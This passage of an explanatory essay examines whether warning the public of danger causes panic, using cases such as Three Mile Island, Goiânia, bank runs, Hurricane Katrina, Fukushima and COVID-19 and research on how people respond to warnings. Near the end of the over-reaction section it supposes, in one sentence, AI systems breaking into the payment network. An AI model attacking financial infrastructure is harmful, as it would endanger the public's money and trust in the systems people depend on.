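This fits Drury's theory that shared danger turns strangers into a group. It also complicates arguments from the disaster record, because the solidarity of the London bombings may depend on a danger that people can see and agree about. A frightening but indefinite threat could bring less of it. The interviews probably also understate the distress, because they took place more than four years later and the team, for good ethical reasons, did not interview volunteers who scored high on tests for anxiety or depression.

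The Oxford Street crowd does not meet the definition of panic. Many people were acutely afraid and fled, but most did not abandon or trample others, and running was sensible given what they knew. Thirty-six of the 39 knew about the recent terrorist attacks. About half first noticed something wrong when they saw other people running, and several looked for more information before joining in. Since 2015, British government advice has been to run from an armed attack. Ignoring a real attack can be fatal, whereas running from a false alarm takes up part of an afternoon. Turin might come closer to the definition, but the Bethnal Green inquiry showed that a death toll alone is not enough to establish panic.

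Warnings may have made these false alarms more likely. False alarms became more common from 2015, after Islamist attacks in Europe, and peaked in 2017, when Britain suffered several attacks. They did not rise after the far-right attack in Norway in 2011, which killed 77 people but which the researchers think felt less relevant to the British public. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared ten yearly totals on graphs. But if alertness does make people quicker to run, a campaign that raises alertness could also cause more false alarms. Barr and colleagues considered that risk and still recommended that the authorities keep informing the public, because concealing threats can damage trust. That is a judgement about priorities, which their interviews could not test.

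### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and part of the core melted. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island*, this advice covered about 5,000 people, but more than 140,000 left. The source is a campaign group, but its evacuation figure agrees with the usual estimate of about 144,000 people from within fifteen miles of the plant.

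The comparison somewhat exaggerates the over-response, because young children could not leave alone and few pregnant women would have gone without their families. If each of the 5,000 had taken two relatives, 15,000 people would have left in keeping with the advice, but more than nine times that many did leave.

People had heard a lot of conflicting advice by then. The day before the advisory, according to a press report held by Dickinson College, Thornburgh told reporters that there was "no cause for alarm" and no reason to disrupt daily life, including for pregnant women and little children. According to Time, he doubted the power company's reassurances but had carefully avoided saying anything that might cause panic. On Friday morning, senior officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, recommended an evacuation after hearing that the plant's waste gas tanks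 had filled. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report about the tanks was wrong, and the official who telephoned the state apparently chose the distance, ten miles downwind, himself.

Thornburgh then asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors with the windows shut. Later he advised pregnant women and young children to leave, closed schools, and told four counties with nearly 900,000 residents to prepare for evacuation. In about a day, a family living six miles away with a toddler would have heard that nothing was wrong, that they should stay indoors, and that they might soon have to leave. Driving away was a reasonable response to those messages.

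The contradictions were not the only cause of the exodus. Meyer, a reporter for the Pennsylvania broadcaster WITF, writes that some families left on the Wednesday, before any advice to go. Later that year, Cynthia Flynn led a telephone survey for the NRC that asked households why they had left. Roughly nine in ten said that the situation had seemed dangerous, about four in five said that the information was confusing, and around three quarters wanted to avoid the danger and confusion of a forced evacuation. Respondents could give several reasons, so the survey can't show how many would have stayed if officials had been consistent. The wish to avoid a forced evacuation is a reason to leave early, because someone who expects the roads to fill up has good cause to go before they do.

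The departure was not mass panic. Families left together, mostly by car, and many had several days to think about it. Official estimates later put the average radiation dose to people nearby below that of a chest X-ray, so leaving probably protected few of them. But Three Mile Island Alert says the plant released large amounts of radiation that nobody measured. Residents could not have known the dose at the time.

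The over-response still did harm. Households lost wages and paid for travel, and if the accident had become worse, cars from outside the danger zone could have blocked the way for people inside it. Geographers who studied the accident called this flight from outside the zone an "evacuation shadow", and emergency planners still worry about it. The President's Commission that investigated concluded that the accident's most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, which was worst among plant workers, people living within five miles and families with preschool children. This supports the modest argument that frightening news hurts people.

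### Goiânia

After a radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987, far more people sought help than needed it. Two men had taken a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and sold parts of it for scrap. The machine contained caesium-137, a radioactive powder that glowed blue in the dark, and the scrap dealer was so delighted with it that he gave some to friends and relatives. About two weeks passed before a physicist identified the source, and four people died of radiation sickness within weeks.

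When the news broke, the authorities set up a screening centre in a football stadium. Teams checked about 112,800 people and found caesium on or in the bodies of 249, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 report on the accident. John Petterson, who studied the accident's social effects, reported that about 5,000 of the first 60,000 people in line had rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, which are also early signs of radiation sickness, but that none of the 5,000 was contaminated.

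Their symptoms resemble what Aguirre calls mass hysteria. Fear of having swallowed a deadly powder can make a person vomit. But the queue itself is poor evidence of irrationality. Caesium had spread through homes and businesses on people's hands and clothes, the early symptoms of exposure look like food poisoning, and nobody could see traces of the powder in daylight. The test was free, so a resident who guessed that she had one chance in 450 of being contaminated had good reason to spend an afternoon finding out.

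Some of those in the stadium may not have felt ill or especially afraid. Hotels and airlines elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, and the authorities issued certificates showing that the holder was uncontaminated. Travellers and traders therefore had a reason to queue unrelated to their health, so fear only partly explains why 112,800 people came.

The refusals by hotels and airlines are harder to defend, and so is the behaviour of the crowd at the funeral of a six-year-old girl whom the caesium had killed. Around 2,000 people gathered, and some threw stones and bricks to stop the burial because they thought her coffin would poison the cemetery, although workers had lined it with lead to prevent that. Fear led these people to harm a grieving family, which partly fits the everyday sense of panic, though they gained or lost little themselves and were not running away. The people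 queuing for the test did not panic in either sense. Even so, 112,800 people would overwhelm most cities' clinics, and a hospital that had to examine 450 worried people for every patient could easily miss the patient.

### Empty shelves in March 2020

In the weeks before Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, supermarkets ran out of pasta, toilet paper and soap, and newspapers printed pictures of overflowing trolleys. Kantar, a market research firm that tracks the purchases of about 100,000 British shoppers, reported in March 2020 that only 3 per cent of those who bought dried pasta, and 6 per cent of those who bought liquid soap, had bought extraordinary amounts.

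*Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), by the economists Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith, found large increases in British demand for food staples and household supplies just before the lockdown. More households than usual bought these products, but the average amount per trip rose only a little. All income groups bought more, and wealthier households increased their purchases the most.

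A made-up shop shows how small increases can empty a shelf. Suppose that 1,000 households use the shop, and that in a normal week 200 of them buy two packets of pasta each. The shop sells 400 packets and stocks 500. If six of the 200 take fifteen packets each while everybody else shops as usual, sales rise to 478, which the stock still covers. If instead 400 households buy their normal two packets, the shop needs 800. The pasta runs out after 250 households, leaving 150 with none, although no customer has bought more than usual.

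Supermarkets keep little spare stock because customers normally shop on different days. Any news that leads many of them to shop in the same week will empty the shelves, whether or not it frightens them. In March 2020 shoppers also had good reason to buy more. The government was about to tell people to stay at home, where they would need the meals they usually ate at work or school. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith concluded that limits on how much each customer could buy were unlikely to prevent the shortages, because few people were buying very large amounts.

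Like the shopper with a few extra tins, most of these buyers were not panicking according to the checklist. The few who filled their garages come closer to panic, and they might have emptied a small shop on their own. The ordinary purchases also did harm, because households that could not afford to buy ahead found less on the shelves when they came for their usual shopping.

### A bank run in numbers

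Bank runs work in a similar way, except that people gain more by going early and latecomers' losses are permanent. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the mechanism in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

Suppose 100 people each deposit £100, and the bank lends out all £10,000. The bank doubles its money if it holds the loans for two years, but gets back only what it lent if it calls them in after one. It promises £125 to anyone who withdraws after a year and splits whatever remains among those who wait until the second year. In a normal year, 20 people need their money early. They withdraw £2,500, the remaining £7,500 doubles to £15,000, and each of the 80 who waited receives £187.50.

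So a depositor who doesn't need the money early should wait if the others do. The table shows what happens if more people withdraw after one year.

| People who withdraw after one year | Bank pays out | Left in loans, then doubled | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £2,500 | £7,500, then £15,000 | £187.50 |
| 60 | £7,500 | £2,500, then £5,000 | £125 |
| 70 | £8,750 | £1,250, then £2,500 | £83.33 |
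| 80 or more | £10,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Waiting pays more than the £125 on offer today if fewer than 60 depositors withdraw, and less if more than 60 do. If a depositor expects all the others to go to the bank, she knows the money will run out after the first 80 people in the queue. She gets nothing if she stays at home. If she joins the queue at a random place, she has an 80 per cent chance of £125, which is worth £100 on average. She is therefore better off joining, even if she knows that the loans are sound and the run is a mistake.

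Every other depositor can reason the same way, so the expectation of a run is enough to cause one. Most depositors end up worse off than if everyone had left their money in, but none would have done better by being the only one to wait. People only have to believe that enough others will withdraw, and any public event they all notice can create that belief. They don't have to catch fear from one another or be wrong about the bank's loans. Deposit insurance works because depositors who will get their money back anyway have no reason to hurry.

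Silicon Valley Bank failed in this way in March 2023, after its own announcement triggered a run. On 8 March the bank said it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day, a Thursday, its chief executive asked customers to stay calm, but they tried to withdraw $42 billion, around a quarter of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. US deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The government then guaranteed every deposit, so customers who had waited lost nothing, but they could not have known that on Thursday.

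This case is the best evidence for an executive who fears plain speaking, since a company's true statement set off a rush that destroyed the company within two days. It doesn't fit the definition of panic flight, and it fails the test for mass panic because each customer who withdrew was protecting herself or her firm. It comes closer than any of the other cases to panic in the everyday sense, because fear drove many people to act in a way that hurt others. Calling it a run describes the problem better and makes the remedy clearer, which is to guarantee the deposits.

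### The conditions for costly over-reaction

Three conditions recur in these cases. People gained by acting before others at the bank and in the supermarket, and residents near Three Mile Island thought the same would be true on the roads. The danger was invisible in Goiânia and Pennsylvania, and nobody could find the supposed attacker on Oxford Street, so people had to judge the danger from what others did. Official information conflicted at Three Mile Island, where the governor's effort to avoid alarming people made the reversal sharper. Official signals also misled people on Oxford Street, where armed police were searching for a gunman who didn't exist and many people understandably took the search as proof that he did.

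People who over-reacted were mostly acting reasonably. They had poor information, under-reacting would have harmed them far more than over-reacting, and they could not control what their neighbours did. The stone-throwers at the cemetery and the people who ran from a sick woman in Liverpool were exceptions, because their fear turned against people who were already victims. This is the kind of reaction to worry about when a frightening message gives people someone to blame.

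It is hard to tell how well the three conditions predict over-reaction, because all these cases became well known through the over-reaction. A fair test would list invisible dangers and contradictory announcements, then count how many led to no over-reaction. Nobody seems to have made such a list, but Northern Ireland may offer some examples. Police there recorded 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010, yet Barr and colleagues found only one crowd false alarm in the region's press for the whole decade. They suggest that residents may have got used to the hoaxes, or that reporters may no longer have thought them newsworthy.

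A chief executive's warning that AI might cause a catastrophe would meet two of the conditions, because the danger is invisible and other executives and experts would contradict the warning within hours. But most listeners would have no reason to hurry, because they couldn't buy anything to protect themselves against AI. Investors would have a reason, because those who sell first get a better price. A more specific warning, for example that AI systems were about to break into the payment network, would give ordinary people a reason to withdraw cash before their neighbours did, and an executive would be right to talk to the central bank before making it.

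## Elite panic: why officials expect panic and what withheld warnings have cost

When officials withhold a warning for fear of panic, they are making a prediction that most fieldwork on disasters contradicts. Psychologists have studied how widely people in charge expect panic and what they would do because of it, mostly by giving questionnaires to police officers, safety staff and planners. Nobody seems to have surveyed the ministers and heads of companies who decide whether to warn a whole country.

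### Who expects a panic

*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reports a survey of 448 people in Britain. The respondents included 115 police officers, 120 football stewards and 46 civilian safety professionals, such as emergency planners and coastguards. The comparison groups were 78 students and 89 members of the public who resembled the police in age and sex. Respondents rated statements such as "When there is an emergency, mass panic is inevitable" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so 4 is neutral. The paper gives average scores, not the percentage of each group that believes in panic.

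| Group | Crowds panic | Emergency services don't panic as crowds do | Officials should restrict information | Experts alone should run the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 4.07 | 4.65 | 2.76 | 4.91 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 3.86 | 4.49 | 3.00 | 4.99 |
| Football stewards | 5.77 | 5.11 | 3.75 | 5.33 |
| General public | 5.30 | 5.25 | 3.47 | 5.33 |
| Students | 5.42 | 4.56 | 3.38 | 4.70 |

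The police and the safety professionals were neutral on the claim that crowds panic, though they accepted some of the ideas behind it, for instance that instinct overwhelms thought and that false rumours spread easily through a crowd. The stewards, students and public also accepted the claim itself. Yet every group also thought that people in emergencies cooperate and sometimes act heroically. The police agreed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that people underestimate it, so a survey that asked only about panic would have misrepresented their views.

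All five groups, on average, opposed restricting information, which counts against the idea that a belief in panic leads straight to secrecy. Individuals who believed more strongly in panic were, however, more willing to restrict information, and the belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in their answers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a respondent whose belief in panic was one standard deviation above average would score a little over half a point higher on restricting information. Most police officers with that level of belief would still have favoured telling people.

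The measure of willingness to restrict information was weak, because it combined two statements that correlated at only 0.31. Sympathetic colleagues passed the survey to some of the police officers, who may not have been typical. Drury and colleagues also acknowledge that a questionnaire can't show whether anyone draws on these beliefs during an emergency. They wonder whether people mostly invoke panic afterwards, to shift blame from managers to the crowd.

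Surveys elsewhere have found similar beliefs. In 1993 Fischer and Drain reported that local emergency directors in one Midwestern American state believed that disaster victims panic and become helpless. In 2007 Alexander found that Italian trainees in emergency management were more sceptical than American students, though they still thought panic was a natural reaction. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reports that municipal emergency managers in Japan believed disaster myths about as much as the public did, although people there expect a rise in crime more than they expect panic. It also reports that police, fire and ambulance staff in Israel believed some myths more strongly than the public did.

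Health officials had similar expectations of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *Whose crisis?*, a study based on interviews with German public health officers, medical staff and others, describes a shared concern that the public would panic. Some of the behaviour the interviewees associated with panic never occurred.

### Why the belief lasts

Part of the explanation is cultural. Most people, including officials, have seen far more disasters on screen than in life. *The Myth of Panic* (Palladium, 2021) describes a plot that disaster films have copied from *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which experts discover a looming catastrophe and race to deal with it in secret because they think public panic would be worse.

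Experience doesn't reliably correct the belief either. In the British survey, people who had been through several emergencies answered much like those who had been through none, although only 183 of the 448 respondents said whether they had been through any. An Italian study of police officers found that those who had faced crowd conflict viewed crowds more negatively. An officer usually sees a crowd from the outside, as people run towards him, and may never learn why they ran.

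The belief is also useful to those in charge. Blaming a crowd's panic can divert attention from failures such as locked exits. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, follow the disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney in arguing that expecting panic also gives officials a reason to reassure the public, withhold information and take control of resources, all of which increase their power. These advantages do not show that officials believe in panic because of them. The football stewards in Drury's survey had little power to gain, yet they believed in panic more than any other group in it.

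### From belief to plans

Alkalai Tavori and her colleagues searched the literature on how disaster myths affect the decisions of police, fire and ambulance services. They assessed 859 items and kept 21. Panic was the most common subject, discussed in 14 of them. They describe commanders who centralise control, treat a disaster as a security problem, shut out volunteers and restrict information. They also explain that an assumption about the public can outlast the people who made it once it has entered training manuals and procedures. A fire commander may then withhold a clear warning to follow procedure, regardless of what she believes about crowds.

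Alkalai Tavori and colleagues conclude that the myths influence decisions at several levels of the emergency system, but the evidence is thinner than that suggests. Thirteen of the 21 sources are conceptual papers, and only one study, the 2013 British survey, compared what people believed with how they would prefer to respond. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether officials who reject the myths behave differently in practice.

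Most of the remaining evidence consists of examples. According to Drury and his colleagues, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks because it feared that the public would panic. Clarke writes that while the US Army was destroying its chemical weapons, it insisted that no chemicals could escape. When mustard gas and sarin did escape, it said that surrounding communities had been in no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that they might not believe a real warning either.

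### Fearing panic, causing it, panicking

Clarke and his Rutgers University colleague Caron Chess asked how panic relates to elites, by which they mean people in positions of authority, whereas writers on disasters almost always look for panic among the public. They proposed three relations: elites may fear public panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. These can occur separately. For example, a governor who fears panic may stay calm himself, and his reassurances may leave the public calm too.

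Clarke and Chess drew partly on their own research into the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The events of those weeks can illustrate each relation, but they show how hard it is to prove any of them.

In his 2002 article, Clarke cites Washington's reluctance to tell the public everything about anthrax as an example of leaders thinking people are prone to panic. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, suggested that the first victim might have caught the disease by drinking from a stream. He may have been trying to calm people, or he may have been guessing, since doctors then had one case they could not explain and no contaminated letter.

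Officials may cause panic when people stop believing their reassurances. After the anthrax attacks, some Americans disinfected their post or asked doctors for antibiotics they didn't need. But neither precaution is panic by any strict definition, and the deaths from the letters would have frightened people whatever Thompson said. The confused advice at Three Mile Island is a clearer case of officials provoking an over-reaction.

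On 17 October 2001, after anthrax spores turned up in a Senate office, leaders of the House of Representatives announced that the House would close for several days. The Senate stayed in session. A New York tabloid printed the House leaders' photographs over the word "Wimps". But leaving a building that may contain anthrax is a normal precaution, and the critics might have complained as loudly if the House had stayed open and a member had fallen ill.

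The worst mistake that October fits none of the three relations. Officials immediately tested Senate staff and gave them antibiotics, but kept open the Brentwood sorting office in Washington, which had handled the letter. Two postal workers there died. Government scientists had wrongly believed that spores could not leak from a sealed envelope in dangerous amounts, and that error explains the failure to warn the sorters without any theory of panic.

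### Looting, rumour and "panic panic"

Tierney gives the term "elite panic" a more political meaning. In her account it consists of:

- fear of social disorder;
- fear of poor people, minorities and immigrants;
- an obsession with looting and property crime;
- willingness to resort to deadly force;
- action on the basis of rumour.

Her main case is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Two days after the storm, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and go after looters. He later told Oprah Winfrey's television audience that hooligans were killing and raping people in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter. The authorities recovered six bodies there, and none was a murder victim. On 4 September, police answering a report of gunfire at the Danziger Bridge shot six unarmed people, two of whom died.

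The deaths at the bridge are known to have resulted at least partly from official fear, since rumours of armed gangs had spread among the police for days. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a paper by Drury and others, attributes many more deaths to the coercive response as a whole. That is plausible, because people were waiting on roofs while officers guarded shops, but nobody has a good count of the people those officers would otherwise have reached.

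Tierney's five criteria don't mention warnings. A leader could meet all of them and still warn the public fully about an approaching storm, or could conceal a danger without any interest in looters. Popular use has merged elite panic with the withholding of warnings, largely through Rebecca Solnit, whose *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) made the term widely known. Schneier's *Elite Panic* (2013) quotes an interview in which Solnit argues that elites believe human nature is selfish and monstrous, and suggests that they may be generalising from their own. *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, uses the term for a fearful distrust of the people that leads leaders to restrict information.

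Solnit's explanation fits badly with the British survey. If powerful people expected panic because they were selfish themselves, the belief should be strongest among the powerful. In Drury's sample, the general public believed in panic more than the police did, and was also the most confident that the emergency services were immune to it. Officials who expect panic share that belief with the public.

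In *Fear of Fear* (2003), Peter Sandman, who advises governments on how to talk about risk, and Jody Lanard describe a more ordinary reaction. They coined the term "panic panic" for officials who wrongly judge that the public is about to panic, feel panicky themselves and adopt unwise measures to calm everyone down. Sandman and Lanard trace the error to an assumption that any fear is close to panic. Officials who assume this see people wearing masks or buying antibiotics and conclude that the public is out of control, when those people may be rehearsing for something worse.

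They also identify a motive that officials are less likely to admit. People who warn the public get blamed by colleagues, the press and the industries that suffer. When the World Health Organization (WHO) advised travellers to avoid Toronto during the SARS outbreak of 2003, Canadian officials attacked it for the damage to tourism. If the danger passes, people remember the warning as a false alarm, and they may do so even if the warning averted the danger. An official therefore has good reason to keep quiet even if she is certain that nobody will panic. She may well give panic as her reason, because admitting that she is worried about her job would look worse.

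### The 2004 tsunami

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed about 227,000 people. Sandman and Lanard wrote in a note added to their essay eleven days later that officials and experts who knew the wave might be coming had decided not to warn the public because they feared panic.

No official inquiry seems to have established that, and the known facts point at least as much to other causes. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii first estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 8.0. It was about 9.1, and an earthquake that large is far more likely to cause an ocean-wide tsunami. The countries around the Indian Ocean had no shared warning system, and the centre had no established contacts in most of them. In Thailand, where the waves arrived roughly two hours after the earthquake, newspapers reported that government meteorologists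 had held back partly because the hotels were full for the holidays and a false alarm would damage tourism. A former head of their department, Smith Dharmasaroja, had warned of such a tsunami in 1998, and local officials had accused him of scaring visitors away.

If those reports are right, the meteorologists feared being wrong and costing the resorts money. Both fears resemble the fear of criticism more than the fear of panic. More than 5,000 people died in Thailand, and many could have escaped by walking a short way inland had they been warned. Warnings would have saved fewer people than the tsunami's total death toll suggests, however, because about three quarters of the victims died in Indonesia. The first waves reached the coast of Aceh in less than half an hour, which left officials almost no chance to warn people there.

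### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which lost its cooling after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, is better documented. That day, the operators of SPEEDI, a Japanese computer system for predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material, began producing forecasts. Officials gave the forecasts to the US military on 14 March, but the government did not publish any until 23 March. By then thousands of people from the town of Namie had moved north-west to the district of Tsushima and stayed there for several days, in what turned out to be the path of the heaviest fallout.

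On 2 May, Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, told reporters that the government had been concerned that publication would cause panic throughout society. He came close to admitting that fear of panic was the reason, though this was seven weeks after the decision. In August he gave the New York Times a different reason, that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. Both statements may be true. The earthquake had cut off the instruments that measured how much radiation was escaping, so the operators ran the model with a nominal figure. Their maps could show the plume's likely direction but not how dangerous it was. Of Japan's two public inquiries, the government's committee thought the maps could have guided people out of the plume, while parliament's commission thought they were too unreliable for planning an evacuation.

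The people of Namie received a larger dose than they needed to, though it probably did them little physical harm. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no illness among residents that it can attribute to the fallout. Many more people died from the evacuation and the displacement that followed. Fukushima prefecture counts over 2,000 such deaths, many of them among elderly people, including hospital patients whom the authorities moved without proper care. The risk that a warning will lead to a rushed evacuation is a better argument for caution than mass panic, because moving frail people in a hurry can kill more of them than the danger would have, even if nobody panics.

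The harm to trust was probably greater than the harm from the radiation dose. Namie's mayor compared withholding the forecasts to murder, and many residents later doubted accurate official statements about food and soil.

The government kept a second document secret. In late March 2011 Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a worst-case scenario at the prime minister's request. He estimated that if the spent fuel at the plant burned, people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have to leave. The public learned of the scenario only around the turn of the year. Hosono said that it was hypothetical, that residents would have had time to leave, and that the government had worried about causing excessive anxiety.

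Of all these cases, this is the closest to that of an executive who privately thinks a catastrophe is possible. The disaster was unlikely but would have been enormous, and it did not happen. The harm done by secrecy is hard to judge because nobody needed to evacuate Tokyo. If the fuel had burned, some 35 million people would have been unprepared for an evacuation that their government had already considered. But the exodus from around Three Mile Island suggests that publication might have led many people who were in no danger to leave Tokyo.

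### COVID-19

The best record of an official's motive for withholding a warning comes from Donald Trump. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording with his knowledge, that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than a severe flu. Later that month he said publicly that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had always wanted to play the virus down, and added, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic."

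Trump said this at the time, about his own conduct, so it is stronger evidence than anything Hosono said afterwards. His explanation is still open to doubt, because he was talking to the author of a forthcoming book, was seeking re-election and often treated the stock market as a measure of his success. Critics alleged that the election and the stock market were his real reasons. If by "panic" he meant a fall in share prices, the fear was reasonable. But his reassurances did not prevent share prices from falling by about a third between 19 February and 23 March, or shoppers from emptying the supermarkets.

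Researchers at Columbia University estimated that more than 30,000 fewer Americans would have died by early May 2020 if the country had started social distancing a week earlier. Governors, mayors and federal scientists were also responsible for the delay, and nobody can say how much of it was due to what Trump said. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of reassurance by comparing areas according to which of two Fox News programmes viewers favoured. Tucker Carlson had warned about the virus since early February, while Sean Hannity had mostly played it down until March. Areas that favoured Hannity had more cases and deaths in the first weeks of the epidemic. The researchers used the programmes' time slots to try to rule out other differences between the audiences, which makes the result more persuasive than a simple comparison.

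On 2 March, the day after New York's first confirmed case, then mayor Bill de Blasio encouraged residents to go on with their lives and get out on the town, and recommended a film. He was asked about such advice at the end of the month, when thousands of New Yorkers were in hospital. He said that officials had been working with the information they had and had tried to avoid panic and protect people's livelihoods. The city had tested very few people and did not know how far the virus had spread, so fear of panic may have been the least important of these three reasons.

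Palladium reports a similar worry in China, where officials asked the WHO for help telling the public about the virus without causing panic. The request shows that they feared panic, but it does not prove that this fear had kept them silent.

### Y2K

Officials who fear panic don't always conceal the danger. In the late 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers expected some of them to fail when 1999 became 2000. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, came to worry more about the public than about the computers, and said as the date approached that "overreaction becomes one of the biggest remaining problems". The Federal Reserve, which shared Greenspan's concern about withdrawals, ordered about $50 billion in extra banknotes.

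The government talked about the problem throughout. Koskinen's council published regular reports on how ready each industry was, and the Red Cross advised households to keep several days' supplies, as for a storm. Some people bought generators and tinned food, and many took out a little more cash than usual, but no bank run followed and the computers mostly worked.

The banknotes and the publicity may have reassured depositors, much as deposit insurance does. Or the public might not have rushed to the banks even without them, and the Fed spent money guarding against a myth. The first explanation fits the theory of bank runs better. Either way, officials took the possibility of a rush seriously and dealt with it by making a rush pointless, without having to hide anything.

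Y2K also shows that companies can have other reasons for silence. Many firms would not say whether their systems were ready, because their lawyers feared that customers would sue if a statement turned out to be wrong. In 1998 Congress passed a law that gave such statements some protection, to encourage companies to share what they knew.

### Objections to the concept

Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". They used cases to illustrate a way of looking at disasters and did not claim to have measured how often officials panic or cause panic, though later writers have often been less careful about that limit.

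One difficulty is that people choose these cases in hindsight, as they do the well-known over-reactions. Katrina and Fukushima are famous because the response went badly. Cases like Y2K, in which officials feared panic but spoke anyway, get less attention. Cases in which officials kept quiet about a danger that never arrived are particularly hard to find, because such secrets seldom come out.

The word "elite" also covers very different people. Jesse Walker's 2009 *Reason* article, *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, lists official over-reactions to H1N1 that range from the Egyptian government's order to slaughter every pig in the country to Kabul zookeepers' quarantine of Afghanistan's only pig. A president, a police constable and a zookeeper have different information and powers, so little follows from the claim that all of them sometimes over-react.

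Walker's main objection is that what looks like panic among the powerful may be opportunism. Egypt's pig farmers were Christians in a mostly Muslim country, and the government may have used the flu as an excuse to harm them. Russia and China restricted meat imports, which also protected their own farmers. Reason also quotes Clarke and Chess's admission that the claim of elite panic is "controversial" among disaster researchers, who have spent decades trying to get rid of the word "panic".

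Those researchers have reason to object. If people who jump over tables to escape a burning nightclub are not panicking, as Clarke has argued, then a mayor who sends his police after looters isn't either. Nagin had bad information, but he acted on it deliberately and followed the chain of command. He meets almost none of the criteria for mass panic, and officials should be judged by the same standard as crowds. "Elite panic" works better as a name for two plainer claims, that officials overestimate how badly the public will behave and that they sometimes do harm as a result. Surveys support the first claim, at least for police and planners, and Katrina is good evidence for the second.

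Motive is the hardest thing to establish about a withheld warning. A leader who says afterwards that he wanted to avoid panic is giving the most flattering explanation available, since it presents his silence as concern for the public. Notes of what officials said when they made the decision would be better evidence than any later interview, but they are scarce. Japan's nuclear emergency headquarters, which the prime minister chaired, kept no minutes of its meetings in the months after the Fukushima accident.

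## How people respond when they are told of danger

Governments issue warnings often enough for researchers to check whether people panic when they hear one. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) estimated that American authorities issued at least one a day. They reviewed more than 200 studies for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and listed public panic among the myths that fieldwork contradicts. Much of their advice is about getting people to respond at all.

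### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen describe a response as a series of steps that people take roughly in order. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe much the same series through the questions that people ask themselves along the way. Combined, the two accounts look like this:

| Step | What the person has to settle | How people drop out |
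|---|---|---|
| Hear | Has a warning reached me? | They are asleep, out of range or tuned to another station |
| Understand | What is going to happen? | They imagine ankle-deep water when officials mean a wall of it |
| Believe | Is the threat real? | They assume a mistake, or that things are still normal |
| Take it personally | Do I need to protect myself? | They think it will happen to somebody else |
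| Find a response | What can I do, and what would work best? | They know of nothing useful, or have no car |
| Act | Do I have to do it now? | They wait for more certainty or a better moment |

Some people don't become afraid because they never hear the warning or don't understand it. When a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, residents who listened to Spanish-language radio missed the warnings on an English-language station. Auf der Heide reports that even where tornadoes are common, more than a third of the public misunderstand the terms "tornado watch" and "tornado warning". People can misunderstand probabilities too. Mileti and Sorensen note that one person may take a 50 per cent chance to mean that an event is certain, and another may take it to mean that the event is unlikely.

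People who understand a warning usually react first with disbelief. Lindell and Perry cite research showing that people routinely keep treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club in 1977, the comedians continued their act after the audience had heard about the fire, which may have convinced some people that they had time.

Believing a warning isn't always enough to make people act. A recurring theme in this research, according to Mileti and Peek (2000), is that people evacuate or take shelter largely because they have just concluded that they are in imminent danger and that the action suits the circumstances. When Hurricane Carla, a storm of the highest category, approached Galveston Island in Texas in 1961, newspapers reported that more than 100,000 people had fled "in near panic". According to Auf der Heide, 70 to 80 per cent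 of the people on the island stayed, though most knew the storm would cut them off from the mainland.

A warning can easily fail even if most people get through each of the six steps. If nine in ten people got through each one, 53 per cent would act. If eight in ten did, 26 per cent would. Real people don't move through the steps so neatly. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates for a chance to miss school, and an older woman who goes because her daughter insists. But people can fail to act by stopping at any step, whereas over-reacting usually requires them to get through all six and then do more than the danger calls for.

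Before people act on a warning, they compare it with what friends, neighbours and other broadcasts are saying, which sociologists call milling. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that the first response of most people, and perhaps the second and third, is to look for confirmation. This is the main reason that telephone lines jam after a public warning. Most callers are asking relatives whether they have heard the news and what they plan to do, though an official might mistake the jammed lines for a sign of panic.

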